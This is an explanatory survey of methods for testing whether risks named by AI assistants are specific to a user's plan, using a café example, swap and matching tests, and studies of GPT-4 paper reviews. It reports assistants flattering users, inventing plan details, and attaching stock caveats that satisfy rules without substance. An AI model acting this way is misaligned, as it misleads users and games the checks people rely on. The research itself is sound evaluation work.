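# Measuring whether the risks an AI assistant names are specific to the plan

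## What makes a risk specific to a plan, and why measure it?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for a second opinion on plans like changing jobs or opening a shop, and the reply usually includes a warning. Some warnings depend on what the user wrote, while others would apply to almost any plan. Telling them apart is harder than it sounds, but a small body of research, mostly on AI reviews of scientific papers, offers ways to do it.

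A *plan* is a course of action that a user describes to an assistant and asks it to assess. A *named risk* is a single statement by the assistant of how the plan could go wrong. A named risk is *plan-specific* if it applies to this plan because of the plan's details and doesn't apply to most comparable plans. It is *interchangeable* if it would fit most other plans equally well.

Suppose a user who owns one café plans to open a second. The user tells an assistant the rent and the opening date, and mentions that the council may close the new café's street for road works. The assistant could warn that costs may exceed the budget, or that the closure would remove passing trade in the first quarter. Both warnings are sensible, but the one about costs would fit a kitchen renovation or a wedding just as well. The warning about the closure makes sense only for a business that depends on passing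 trade on that street in those months. The user could also respond to it by asking the council for dates or the landlord for a later start to the lease.

### A rule that a stock caveat satisfies

Much of the interest in named risks comes from worry about *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate. Developers write rules against it. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow written specifications of their behaviour, reproduces one such rule, that an assistant asked to critique a user's ideas should act like a "firm sounding board" and not hand out praise.

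Because firmness is difficult to check, a developer might instead require the assistant to name at least one risk before it endorses a plan. The assistant could then tell the café owner that costs may exceed the budget, but that otherwise this is a wonderful idea and they should go ahead. This reply follows the rule but only adds one sentence before the same flattery.

Some safety tests already use rules like this. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons, accepts specialised financial, medical or legal advice as long as the reply includes, anywhere, a disclaimer that the advice may be unreliable and that the person should consult a qualified professional. The rule is meant to measure safety, not sycophancy, and may serve that purpose well enough, but a developer could meet it by attaching the same paragraph to every answer. *WildSEEK* (2026), a set of tests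 for how models handle requests for information, is stricter and calls for a disclaimer that is "present, prominent, and specific". But its description of a failing reply covers only high-stakes guidance with no disclaimer or referral, so a reply with a vague disclaimer fits neither the passing nor the failing description.

Stock caveats are common, at least in medicine. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 replies by 41 models to questions about mental health, and 85% of the replies recommended consulting a professional. The models did adjust to the person asking, making this recommendation in 95% of replies to patients or caregivers and 66% of replies to clinicians who presented the same case. A referral is often good advice in such cases, but a patient can learn very little about their own case from a sentence that appears in 95% of replies.

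### Four properties that come apart

A named risk can be true, be specific to the plan, appear on a list that experts would draw up, and matter to the decision. The café example shows that a risk can have any one of these properties without the other three, though people tend to lump them together as a "good point".

Suppose the café will open in January, serve no alcohol, and already has its sign up. The road works would run from January to March. Suppose also that three experienced café owners who know nothing about this street have listed the usual risks of opening a new café, with overspending and late alcohol licences near the top.

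| Named risk | True? | Specific? | On the experts' list? | Matters to the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some equipment may need repair in the first year | Yes | No | No | No |
| The road works will stop the sign-fitter's van from reaching the door | No | Yes | No | No |
| The alcohol licence may arrive late | No | No | Yes | No |
| Banks call in existing loans when a borrower opens a second site | No | No | No | Yes, if the user believes it |
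| Costs may exceed the budget | Yes | No | Yes | Usually not |
| The closure would remove passing trade in your first quarter | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A risk is plan-specific only if it is true of the plan, and true because of the plan's details. The warning about the sign-fitter's van shows why both parts are needed. It depends on the street and the road works and would make no sense for another plan, so it seems to come from careful reading, but it is wrong because the sign is already up. A test that checks only for details will give an assistant credit for inventing them.

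Researchers often measure *expert overlap*, the share of the assistant's named risks that appear on a list made by experts, or the share of that list that the assistant names. The experts here, who were café owners, had never heard of the closure, so their list omits it. An assistant that named only the closure would therefore score zero, while one that recited overspending and alcohol licences would score fairly well. Experts who had read the whole plan would probably have written a better list, so the measure's usefulness depends heavily on what the experts saw.

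An interchangeable risk can still be useful. A user who has set nothing aside for overruns, for example, should hear about them. Specificity therefore differs from *decision relevance*, which is whether learning of the risk would change what a reasonable person in the user's position does. Specificity also doesn't depend on the subject of the warning. "Costs may exceed the budget" is interchangeable, but "your budget has no line for the extractor fan, and the lease requires one" is specific to this café.

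Human readers can decide which cells of such a table get a yes, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a *model judge*, a language model that scores or compares texts. The researcher gives the judge the plan, the named risk and written scoring instructions, and the judge returns a number or picks the better of two texts. Researchers don't yet know how far to trust these judgments. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) had human raters and two model judges score the same replies to people seeking advice. They measured agreement with *kappa*, a statistic corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. When rating whether comforting words had crowded out useful content, two outside human raters agreed with each other at 0.79, but their average agreed with the judges' average at only 0.49. Ariel and Laban therefore use model judges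 to screen new models cheaply and human raters for the main comparisons.

### The same strategy for every company

The best-known evidence that assistants give similar advice in different situations comes from business strategy. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked models to choose between two options in each of seven common business tensions, such as competing on a distinctive product or on a cheap standard one, or using technology to assist workers or to replace them. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, they tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, over 15,000 simulations. They reasoned that if the models' choices depended on the details of each company, those choices would vary from company to company.

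The models mostly favoured distinctive products, assisting workers and the long term, whatever the company. The researchers named the pattern "trendslop" because the favoured options were also the fashionable ones. Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons first left the preference in place in many cases. Richer descriptions of the company changed the answers somewhat but did not break the pattern. Romasanta and colleagues call this a "limited effect", and *AI Strategy Consulting*, a University of Duisburg-Essen teaching summary of the study, describes the reduction in bias as modest.

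There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to the café. First, if most of the companies in the simulations really would have done better with a distinctive product, a good adviser would have given the same answer most of the time, so agreement alone cannot distinguish that adviser from one who never read the description. Second, and more importantly, the study tested recommendations, not risks. An assistant might tell every café owner in the country to be distinctive and still notice that one of them is about to open behind a row of barriers, but a choice between two options gives it no way to mention the barriers. The study does show that a fluent answer, full of references to the user's company, can reach a conclusion that the details barely affected. Rogelberg quotes the researchers' warning that a model "can sound highly tailored to your situation" while it steers everyone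 the same way.

An assistant's general habits can also make it cautious. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a study of 11 models and nearly 55,000 prompts, many of them about choices that affect the climate. When the researchers asked whether to proceed with a plan, the models agreed 70% of the time if the plan was already in place and 34% of the time if it was new. These figures are also for recommendations, not named risks. But a second café is a new plan, and an assistant that leans against new plans in general may raise objections that have little to do with the café, so an unwelcome warning does not prove that the assistant read the plan closely.

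### From research papers to everyday plans

Most measurements of specificity come from AI-written reviews of research papers, for practical reasons. Several large machine-learning conferences publish their referees' reports, so a researcher can collect thousands of papers, each with criticism from people who know the field. The papers share a format and a length, and both human reviewers and AI models can read the full text. Reviewing also has its own stock caveats, such as the complaint that a paper needs more experiments.

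Hardly any of this holds for a personal or business plan. No one publishes three expert reports on a proposed second café, so a researcher who wants an expert list has to commission it. For *Can ChatGPT exceed humans in construction project risk management?*, for example, researchers recruited 16 risk managers from Finnish construction companies to compare with GPT-4, a model from 2023, and used anonymous peer review to judge the results. Criticism of a plan is also different because its problems haven't happened yet and depend on how much money and patience the user has, whereas another reader can usually check a flaw in a paper against the text.

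The largest difference is that an assistant sees only the part of a plan that the user types. In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) tested this gap with 10 invented people and 30 requests for advice. For each request, they listed facts whose absence could make the usual recommendation unsafe. For instance, someone who wants to train for a marathon might have a heart condition and not mention it. Litvak and Liu then gave five models some background on the person and had a model judge score the replies. Without background, the models raised an average of between 1.75 and 2.55 relevant unknowns per reply. Adding it made the advice better suited to the person, but every model raised fewer unknowns, and the share of replies containing invented information rose from 1% or less to between 3.7% and 11.7%.

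This result is awkward for named risks because the more an assistant knows about the café owner, the more easily it can produce a warning with personal details, some of which may be made up. A reviewer of papers can look up the disputed paragraph, but a researcher with a log of café conversations often cannot tell whether the warning was true. The most important risk may also concern something the user never wrote down. Methods from the study of paper reviews can still be used on plans, since moving a warning from one text to another works the same way in both, but there is no good reason to expect a rate found among conference papers to hold for cafés.

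A non-exhaustive search in October 2026 found no study that directly tests whether the risks assistants name for everyday plans are specific to those plans. The closest is by Ariel and Laban, who wrote 230 scenarios, on topics from money to parenting, and collected 4,134 replies from 18 models. In 130 of the scenarios, a hard fact, such as an eligibility cutoff, prevents the user from getting what they want. Human raters mentally deleted every purely supportive sentence and asked whether a real answer remained. The failure rate in those 130 scenarios ranged from 0% for five of the models to 37.7% for Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Newer models did much better than their predecessors. GPT-4o-mini failed 32.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for GPT-5.4-mini.

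That is encouraging for anyone who fears that assistants will endorse whatever they are told. The same work suggests that flattery and lack of substance are separate faults. Of 80 replies that two people rated for both, 28 were sycophantic and 6 let comfort displace substance, but only 3 had both faults, so a rule against flattery would not by itself produce useful content. But the scenarios contain obstacles that the researchers planted and checked, and most of these are more clear-cut than a street that *may* close. The scoring also counts directing the user to appropriate help as substance, so a stock referral could earn credit.

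Two other papers are closely related. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) uses a model to judge whether good advice would need to push back on the person's account or plan, and separately whether a reply offers a feasible next step specific to the situation. It doesn't check whether the warnings are specific. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) covers risks that five models wrote for categories of merchant, such as grocery stores and dating services. Those risks describe a type of business rather than a particular plan, and the prompt makes every text cover the same five headings, so some similarity between the texts is by design.

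Users already have plenty of advice on how to get better warnings. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues, 2026) cautions that assistants may make weak plans feel stronger than they are. It recommends a *premortem*, in which the user tells the assistant that the plan has already failed and asks why. The suggestion is reasonable, but the tutorial doesn't claim to have tested it. A café owner who tries it may hear that the café failed because of the road works, or because costs exceeded the budget. The simplest way to find out which sort of answer the technique tends to produce is to check whether its warnings apply equally well to somebody else's plan.

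## Does the risk still fit when it is moved to another plan?

In a *swap test*, a researcher takes a risk that an assistant wrote for one plan and checks whether it also fits another plan. The result depends on how the researcher prepares the risks and, above all, on which other plans they pick.

### How to run the test

The researcher first splits the assistant's answer into individual risks. Assistants often put several in one sentence, such as "costs may exceed your budget, and the lease has no break clause" (a break clause lets a tenant leave before the lease ends). A rater who rates both together can't say which one fits another plan.

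The next step is to remove names that identify the plan. Only the word "café" stops "Costs at your second café may exceed the budget" from applying to a wedding, and changing "your second café" to "the project" leaves the risk intact. Deciding which other details to remove is harder. The road works also identify the plan, but the warning about the closure depends on them. Without them, it becomes "you may lose trade in the first quarter", which is a different and much vaguer risk. A workable rule is to remove a detail if the reason for the risk still holds without it.

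The researcher then chooses several *comparison plans* to move the risks to. These need about as much detail as the original plan. If a comparison plan mentions a lease but not its terms, nobody can tell whether a warning about the break clause fits, so the researcher has to add the missing term or leave out that pairing of risk and plan.

Raters judge whether each risk fits each plan, without knowing which plan the risk came from. The original plan appears unmarked among the others, because a rater who recognised it would probably read it charitably and look for reasons to reject the rest. A risk fits a plan if it is true of the plan as described, not just if the two share a subject.

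Finally, the researcher subtracts the average fit elsewhere from the fit at home. Let F be 1 if the risk fits the plan it was written for and 0 if it doesn't, and let F₁ to Fₖ be the same judgments for k comparison plans. Then:

score = F − (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₖ) / k

Suppose the researcher compares the second café with four other plans: a wedding in a marquee with a paid bar, a kitchen renovation, a company's switch to new accounting software, and a bookshop in another town whose five-year lease has no break clause.

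| Named risk | Café | Wedding | Kitchen | Software | Bookshop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs may exceed the budget | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The lease has no break clause | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| The closure would remove passing trade in your first quarter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The road works will stop the sign-fitter's van from reaching the door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
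| The alcohol licence may arrive late | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

The warning about costs fits all four comparison plans, so it scores 0. The warning about the lease fits one of the four, the bookshop, so it scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The warning about the closure fits none of them and scores 1.

The last two rows show why raters must also check each risk against the original plan. The warning about the van fits no other plan, but it is false of the café too, so it scores 0. The licence warning suits the wedding better than the alcohol-free café it was written for, so it gets a negative score. A score of 0 is ambiguous because a true but interchangeable risk and an invented one can both receive it. Publishing both numbers in the subtraction is therefore better than publishing only the difference. With only four comparison plans, changing the judgment on one of them moves the score by 0.25,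 so a serious study would need more.

### Another café or a software migration?

The warning that a new site may need months to build up regular customers fits almost any other new café but not the software migration. A researcher would therefore give it 0 if they compared the plan only with other cafés, and 1 if they compared it only with the migration.

For a plan to open a café, another café is a hard test because the two share ordinary troubles such as rent, staffing and a slow start. A risk will fail to fit the second café only if it depends on something particular to the first. A software migration is an easy test because almost any risk involving customers or premises fails to fit it. A developer could raise the score by choosing unrelated plans such as weddings and migrations, so an average of 0.9 means very little without a list of the comparison plans. Choosing the plans at random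 from a large pool, before anyone has seen the assistant's risks, prevents the developer from picking easy ones.

The closest comparison isn't always the best one. A bookshop next door to the new café would lose passing trade to the same road works, so the closure warning would score 0 against it, even though the café owner needs to hear that warning. Small cafés in other places are a more sensible choice. A researcher could also compare against one group of similar plans and one group of unrelated plans, and report the scores separately. The warning about regular customers would score low against other cafés and high against unrelated plans, because it is specific to opening a café but not to opening this one. Someone who has never run a café may still find it useful, but this owner already has one and presumably remembers its first months.

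### A version in securities law

US companies that sell securities to the public must describe the risks to investors, and Item 105 of Regulation S-K applies something close to a swap test to those descriptions. According to FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors* (2025), the rule discourages listing risks that "could apply generically to any registrant or any offering" (a registrant is a company that files with the regulator). A company that includes such risks anyway must put them at the end of the section, under the heading "General Risk Factors". It must also explain concisely how each risk affects the company or its securities.

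This test is easy to pass because "any registrant" is a very wide set of comparison plans. A bank's warning that borrowers may default would fit every other bank but not a shoe manufacturer, so on a literal reading the bank need not call it general. The company also sorts its own risks, without blind raters, and has reasons to judge them leniently.

The SEC, the US securities regulator, heard this objection before it adopted the separate heading in *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020). Several commenters said that companies would struggle to tell specific risks from general ones, and asked for a clearer distinction. Another feared that the "general" label could weaken the legal protection that cautionary language gives a company, so companies might label most or all of their risks as specific. The SEC declined to clarify the distinction, reasoning that companies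 already have to explain how each risk affects them and should therefore be able to tell whether it is specific or general. It also encouraged companies to tailor their risk descriptions to keep them out of the general section.

A company can tailor a risk through real analysis, but it can also just add the name of its head office to a stock sentence. Removing names in a swap test is meant to catch this trick.

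The rule hasn't made risk sections short. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival* (2026), SEC chair Paul Atkins said that the risk section is on average one of the longest in a company's annual report, and that it grew at many large companies after the 2020 changes. Length is only a rough guide, since a long section could consist entirely of specific risks, but Atkins clearly thinks many of the risks are generic. He suggested two remedies. If the section is meant to inform investors, the SEC or the company could publish the risks common to most companies separately, and the annual report could refer to them. If companies mainly use the section to defend themselves in court, the SEC could protect them from liability for omitting common risks. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes what appears to be a line-by-line review of Regulation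 S-K, still under way in November 2026, so Item 105 may yet change.

### GPT-4's reviews of research papers

The actual measurements come from feedback on research papers. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 review 3,096 accepted papers from 15 journals in the *Nature* family and 1,709 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, including some that were rejected or withdrawn. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the numbers are useful mainly for showing how the method behaves.

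GPT-4 received the first 6,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each paper, enough to cover the average ICLR paper but only about half of the average *Nature*-family paper. In one pass, it wrote about the paper's significance and novelty, reasons to accept it, reasons to reject it, and possible improvements.

Liang and colleagues used GPT-4 again to compare these reviews with the ones human referees had written. It first listed the criticisms in each review. It then paired comments from two lists that made the same point and rated their similarity from 5 to 10. Early trials showed that GPT-4 was too lenient, so the researchers kept only pairs rated 7 or higher.

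They checked both steps by hand. Extraction had an *F1 score* of 96.8% on 639 reviews. F1 combines precision (the share of reported items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that are reported). Matching was less accurate, with precision of 77.7%, recall of 87.8% and F1 of 82.4% on 12,035 pairs of comments. The system reported 882 matches where the human checkers found 780, so it probably overstates overlap a little, both for GPT-4 and for human reviewers. In a sample of 800 pairs, the checkers agreed with one another 89.8% of the time.

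The main measure was the share of GPT-4's comments that matched a comment by one human reviewer of the same paper. The researchers also compared human reviewers with each other. To make this comparison fair, they counted only as many of the first reviewer's comments as GPT-4 had made on that paper. They then compared GPT-4's review of one paper with the human reviews of a different one, a swap they call shuffling. For the journals, the other paper came from the same journal and broad category, such as biological sciences or health sciences. For ICLR, it was a random paper from the same year.

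| | GPT-4 and one reviewer | Two human reviewers | GPT-4 and a reviewer of another paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* family | 30.85% | 28.58% | 0.43% |
| ICLR | 39.23% | 35.25% | 3.91% |

Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4's feedback on a paper shared about as many points with a human review of that paper as two human reviews shared with each other, but hardly any with reviews of other papers. They argued that generic feedback would match reviews of other papers nearly as well, and concluded that GPT-4's feedback is specific to the paper.

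After shuffling, the overlap at ICLR was still about nine times the overlap at the journals. The choice of comparison papers may explain part of this gap. Every ICLR paper is about machine learning, and reviewers in that field often ask for the same things, such as tests on more datasets. Two biology papers in *Nature Communications* may have almost nothing in common. But the two collections also differ in other ways, since the journal papers had all been accepted and their reviews were about twice as long. Pairing ICLR papers on the same narrow topic would have been more like comparing one café with another, and would probably have left more overlap.

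The overlap before shuffling also depends on the paper. It was 30.63% for the ICLR papers chosen for talks, roughly the top 5% of those accepted, and 47.09% for rejected papers. Agreement between human reviewers rose similarly, from 23.54% to 43.80%. Liang and colleagues suggest that rejected papers have more obvious flaws. If so, a reviewing system's overlap could rise just because it was given worse papers.

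### What the fall in overlap can't show

The shuffle is good evidence that GPT-4 didn't write the same review for every paper, but it doesn't quite support the stronger claim that the comments were "paper-specific". The researchers checked whether the other paper's reviewer had made the same comments, not whether the comments would be true of that paper.

Reviewers leave out many valid points. Two people who review the same *Nature*-family paper share less than a third of their comments by this measure. A comment from GPT-4 could therefore be fair to the second paper without matching anything in its reviews.

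Generic comments that human reviewers never write are a bigger problem. Suppose an AI reviewer makes ten comments on every paper. Three describe flaws that a human reviewer also noticed, and the other seven are stock comments that no human reviewer makes. The overlap would be 30% for the right paper and zero for the wrong one, almost exactly the journal result, although 70% of the comments would fit any paper. The stock comments match no human comments before or after the shuffle, so they don't affect the drop in overlap.

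Nobody has shown that GPT-4's reviews looked like this, but other results in the same study make it a reasonable worry. On ICLR papers, GPT-4 commented on the implications of the research 7.27 times as often as human reviewers did, and asked for experiments on more datasets 2.19 times as often. Liang and colleagues also sent GPT-4's feedback to 308 researchers who had volunteered their own papers. About a third (32.9%) found it less specific than many human reviews but more specific than some, 17.3% found it about as specific, and 14% found it more specific than many. Liang and colleagues reasonably read these ratings as further evidence that the feedback isn't generic, but they also say the system's most important limitation is in giving specific and actionable feedback, and one participant called its reasons "too vague and not domain specific". That complaint is hard to reconcile with an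 overlap of 0.43% unless the shuffle misses some of the vagueness.

If a stock comment is as likely to match a reviewer of the wrong paper as a reviewer of the right one, the shuffled figure estimates how much of the original overlap came from stock comments. That is about 1.4% of the overlap for the journals (0.43 out of 30.85) and about 10% for ICLR (3.91 out of 39.23). So when GPT-4 and a human reviewer made the same point, they had usually both responded to the paper itself.

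Even these estimates may be too low, because a matching system might miss identical complaints about papers on different subjects. It might rate a request for more comparisons in a speech recognition paper as only moderately related to the same request for a protein structure paper, and discard the pair. The published description of the shuffle includes no step for removing words specific to a paper's subject.

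The shuffle cannot show whether the comments that matched no reviewer were insightful or empty. These made up 42% of GPT-4's comments on the journal papers and 23% on the ICLR papers.

A swap test on plans avoids this problem because raters judge directly whether a risk fits the other plan. It also needs no list of expert criticisms, but it is laborious. Checking each of twenty risks against the original plan and four others takes 100 judgments from every rater. Researchers can use a model judge for some of this work, or train a critic to tell real pairs from shuffled ones, but they would then need to find out how often the model is wrong.

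### Measuring similarity instead of counting matches

*REVIEWER2* (Gao, Brantley and Joachims, 2024) measures how similar two whole reviews are instead of matching their comments. It uses BertScore, which compares texts through numerical representations of their words in context, so a paraphrase can score highly.

For each AI-written review i, let Hᵢ be its highest similarity to any human review of the same paper. For every other paper, find the review's highest similarity to any of that paper's human reviews, and let Aᵢ be the average of these values. With m papers in total:

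specificity = average of (Hᵢ − Aᵢ) over all m papers

This has the same form as the swap score, with similarity to human reviews in place of fit. Gao and colleagues estimated Aᵢ from randomly chosen papers, repeated the shuffle ten times and averaged the results. Reviews tend to resemble one another in tone and layout whatever the paper, which raises both Hᵢ and Aᵢ, so the subtraction largely cancels this effect.

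The researchers used the measure to track models as they learned to write reviews, and found that training could make the reviews more generic. After 500 training steps, one model described a paper's "simple and efficient differentiable data generation pipeline". After 2,000 steps, it wrote "The paper is well-written and straightforward." Across six collections of papers, reviews became less specific with further training when the models had no instructions about what to discuss, but more specific when prompts named the aspects each review should cover.

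Gao and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Human reviewers of the same paper raise different points, and a model that learns from all of them without being told which point to pursue does best by writing general remarks that are roughly right for everyone. An assistant that has learned from many people's advice on similar plans might come to write "costs may exceed the budget" for the same reason, though the experiment didn't test advice.

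The example also shows a weakness in the measure. The sentence from step 500 is more specific, but it describes the paper without criticizing it. Because the formula uses whole reviews, a good summary of the paper or words from its subject can raise the score. Even a routine request for "more experiments on protein folding" will look closer to reviews of a protein-folding paper than to reviews of a speech paper. For the café, an assistant could raise its score by repeating the owner's description before giving the usual warning about costs. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) raises the same objection to whole-review similarity in general: it mixes wording with content, so it can't establish that two reviews raise the same problem. Scores based on repeated wording have this weakness too.

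### Newer comparisons without a shuffle

A non-exhaustive search found no shuffle experiment more recent than the one by Gao and colleagues. The shuffle reported in Liang's 2026 Stanford dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, is the 2023 experiment. The search therefore found no published figure of this kind for current models, and the old figures are a poor guide to how specific today's assistants are.

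More recent work mostly measures how much AI reviews resemble each other. *Twice-Told Critiques* extracts criticisms from real reviews and counts the problems shared by two reviews of the same paper. At ICLR, pairs of reviews that a detector had flagged as AI-written overlapped more than unflagged pairs, by 3.0 percentage points in 2024–2025 and 4.5 points in 2026–2027. Across five journal sources, the gap was 5.4 points. The AI reviews could be converging on stock complaints or on the same real flaws. Pairing flagged reviews of *different* papers would help separate the two explanations, since only stock complaints should recur across papers.

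*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares reviews of different papers, using 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026. Fully AI-generated reviews had an average similarity of 0.486 to one another, against 0.467 for all other reviews, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations. The difference rose to 0.35 for the sections on weaknesses and questions alone, which suggests that the resemblance extends beyond summaries and polite openings. But two reviews can sound alike and criticise different things, and a similarity score doesn't measure whether a weakness found in one paper is also present in the other.

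## Can a reader tell which plan a risk was written for?

In a *matching test*, a reader sees a risk and tries to work out which plan the assistant wrote it for. If readers do no better than guessing, nothing in the risk ties it to its plan. This test is less demanding than the swap test, which needs raters who read closely enough to say whether a risk is true of another plan. The right answer isn't open to dispute, because the researcher already knows which plan the risk was written for. The reader can be a person, but in the studies described here it is always a language model.

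### Two forms of the test

In one form of the test, the reader gets a single risk and several plans, and picks the plan the risk was written for. The plans could be the café, wedding, kitchen, software and bookshop plans from the swap test. Given "The closure would remove passing trade in your first quarter", the reader will pick the café. "Costs may exceed the budget" could belong to any of the five, so the reader has to guess and will be right about one time in five. A researcher can also reverse the task by giving the reader one plan and asking which of several risks was written for it.

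In the other form, the reader sees one plan and one risk and says whether the pair is real (the risk was written for that plan) or shuffled (the plan was drawn at random). This form is easier for the reader when plans are long. As in a swap test, the result of either form depends on which other plans the researcher uses.

Matching doesn't show whether a risk is true, which is a serious drawback. Any reader would match the false warning about the sign-fitter's van to the café, so a researcher has to check for truth separately.

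### Why matching measures specificity

Suppose a researcher gives an assistant a large pool of plans and records the first risk it names for each, repeating this many times. P(risk given plan) is the probability that the assistant names a certain risk first for one plan. P(risk) is the same probability averaged over the whole pool. *Pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, compares the two:

PMI = log P(risk given plan) − log P(risk)

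In one invented case, the assistant names the closure first 30% of the time for the café and 2% across the pool. In another, it names cost overruns first 60% of the time for the café and 50% across the pool.

| Named risk | P(risk given plan) | P(risk) | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The closure would remove passing trade in your first quarter | 0.30 | 0.02 | 2.71 |
| Costs may exceed the budget | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

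The assistant warns the café owner about costs twice as often as about the closure. But the plan makes the closure warning 15 times as probable as usual, and the cost warning only 1.2 times as probable. A PMI of zero would mean that the plan made no difference to a warning's probability.

These probabilities also determine how well a reader can match risks to plans. A reader who knows them all might have to choose between the café and four other plans, each with the average probability of the risk. The chance that the closure warning came from the café is then 0.30 / (0.30 + 4 × 0.02), or 79%. For the cost warning it is 0.60 / (0.60 + 4 × 0.50), or 23%, hardly better than the 20% from guessing. Dividing every probability in these fractions by P(risk) turns each one into the exponential of a PMI without changing the results. The best possible reader is therefore, in effect, comparing the risk's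 PMI across the plans.

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) gives the rule that an ideal reader would follow to tell real pairs of plans and risks from shuffled ones. In this setting, the reader accepts a pair if the risk is more probable given the plan than it is in general, which means that the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI) is above zero.

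PMI can score a rare, silly warning higher than a useful one. If the assistant mentions the sign-fitter's van 1% of the time for the café and 0.01% of the time across the pool, the PMI is 4.61, well above that of the closure.

### Real pair or shuffled pair?

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, a paper they have since revised, turn the second form of the test into a single number:

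score = share of real pairs accepted + share of shuffled pairs rejected − 1

Suppose a reader accepts 90% of real pairs and rejects 70% of shuffled ones. The score is 0.90 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.60. If the assistant writes only stock caveats, such as "costs may exceed the budget", the reader still accepts 90% of real pairs but rejects only 15% of shuffled ones, because the same caveat fits both a café and a wedding. The score falls to 0.90 + 0.15 − 1 = 0.05. A reader who accepts every pair scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

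These scores also equal the share of real pairs accepted minus the share of shuffled pairs accepted, or 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. The swap score uses the same subtraction, but with judgments about whether a risk fits the plan instead of guesses about where the risk came from.

A careless reader lowers the score even when the risks are specific to the plan. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025), which uses the same measure, states that the score never overstates the information two texts share and is exact only for the best possible reader. Two assistants' scores are therefore comparable only if the same reader produced both.

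Robertson and Koyejo preferred this score to an average of PMIs for theoretical reasons. PMI has no upper limit, so a few very rare cases can dominate the average. They prove that, without assumptions about the texts, the most shared information anyone can safely claim from a sample using average PMI grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. The yes-or-no score cannot exceed 1, and the highest value anyone can safely claim for it quickly approaches 1 as the sample grows.

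To test the score, they used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write texts in ten domains: two collections of translations, seven of summaries, and one of reviews of 100 ICLR papers. In each domain, about 30 different prompts asked for faithful work, unusual styles, deliberate distortion or minimal effort. The same model then acted as the *critic*, which tells real pairs from shuffled ones. It judged whether two responses came from the same source, without seeing the source itself.

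The main results are *AUC* values, which here give the probability that the critic scores a pair of faithful responses above a pair in which one response is distorted or lazy, so 0.5 is chance. The critic averaged 0.73 across the ten domains. For comparison, Robertson and Koyejo asked the model which of two responses was *better* and let it see the source. This quality judge averaged 0.66, even after they combined its verdicts over many comparisons.

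They then tampered with the responses in one domain, summaries of Reddit stories, by flipping the case of every fifth character, inserting meaningless tags or markers, or padding the text with a row of Xs. The critic's AUC stayed between 0.71 and 0.76 under these four attacks (the abstract gives a slightly wider range, 0.70 to 0.77). The quality judge's AUC was between 0.54 and 0.67 with the source, and about 0.5 without it.

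Robertson and Koyejo present this as evidence that the critic is more robust, but the critic already scored higher on these summaries before the attacks, at 0.77 against 0.66. Both scores fell by about 0.04 on average across the four attacks, so most of the critic's advantage under attack was there beforehand. The attacks also look nothing like what an assistant would do to make a vague warning seem tailored.

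The theory behind the method has a similar gap. Rewriting a response without going back to the source can't add information about the source, according to a standard result in information theory. Distorting or padding a response this way therefore can't raise the true amount of information it shares with another response. But an assistant that goes back to the source can copy out details that the other response is also likely to contain. Robertson and Koyejo admit that such unhelpful overlap could raise the score, and they did not test an assistant that adds as much detail as possible, useful or not.

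Robertson and Koyejo's critic did barely better than chance on paper reviews, with an AUC of 0.54. Reviews are the domain most like criticism of a plan, so the critic may also do poorly on plans. Reviews written from extremely brief notes received an average score of 0.894, against 0.901 for faithful reviews and 0.818 for reviews by real ICLR referees. Robertson and Koyejo attribute the result to the difficulty of the task, since a review is about a twentieth of the length of the paper. Every AI-written review also began with a summary of the paper, which may have contributed by letting the critic match two reviews even if their criticisms were empty.

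### Asking a model for the probabilities

PMI gives each risk its own score, but it requires two probabilities that nobody knows. In *PromptNCE*, Woodrow and Piech (2026) tested whether a language model can estimate them from a prompt alone.

It is hard for a model to estimate the probability of a single answer with nothing to compare it to. PromptNCE therefore mixes the real answer with *distractors*, which are answers from other cases, and has the model divide 100% among all of them. This resembles the first form of the matching test, except that the model gives percentages instead of picking one option.

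If a short list leaves out likely risks, a model that must divide 100% among the listed risks will give them too much probability. Suppose the list contains the closure, with a true probability of 0.30, and four distractors that together have a probability of 0.02. Cost overruns, at 0.60, are not on the list. The model should then give the closure 0.30 / 0.32, or 94%, instead of 30%. PromptNCE adds an option called OTHER for everything not listed, so the model can give the closure 30%, the distractors 2% and OTHER 68%.

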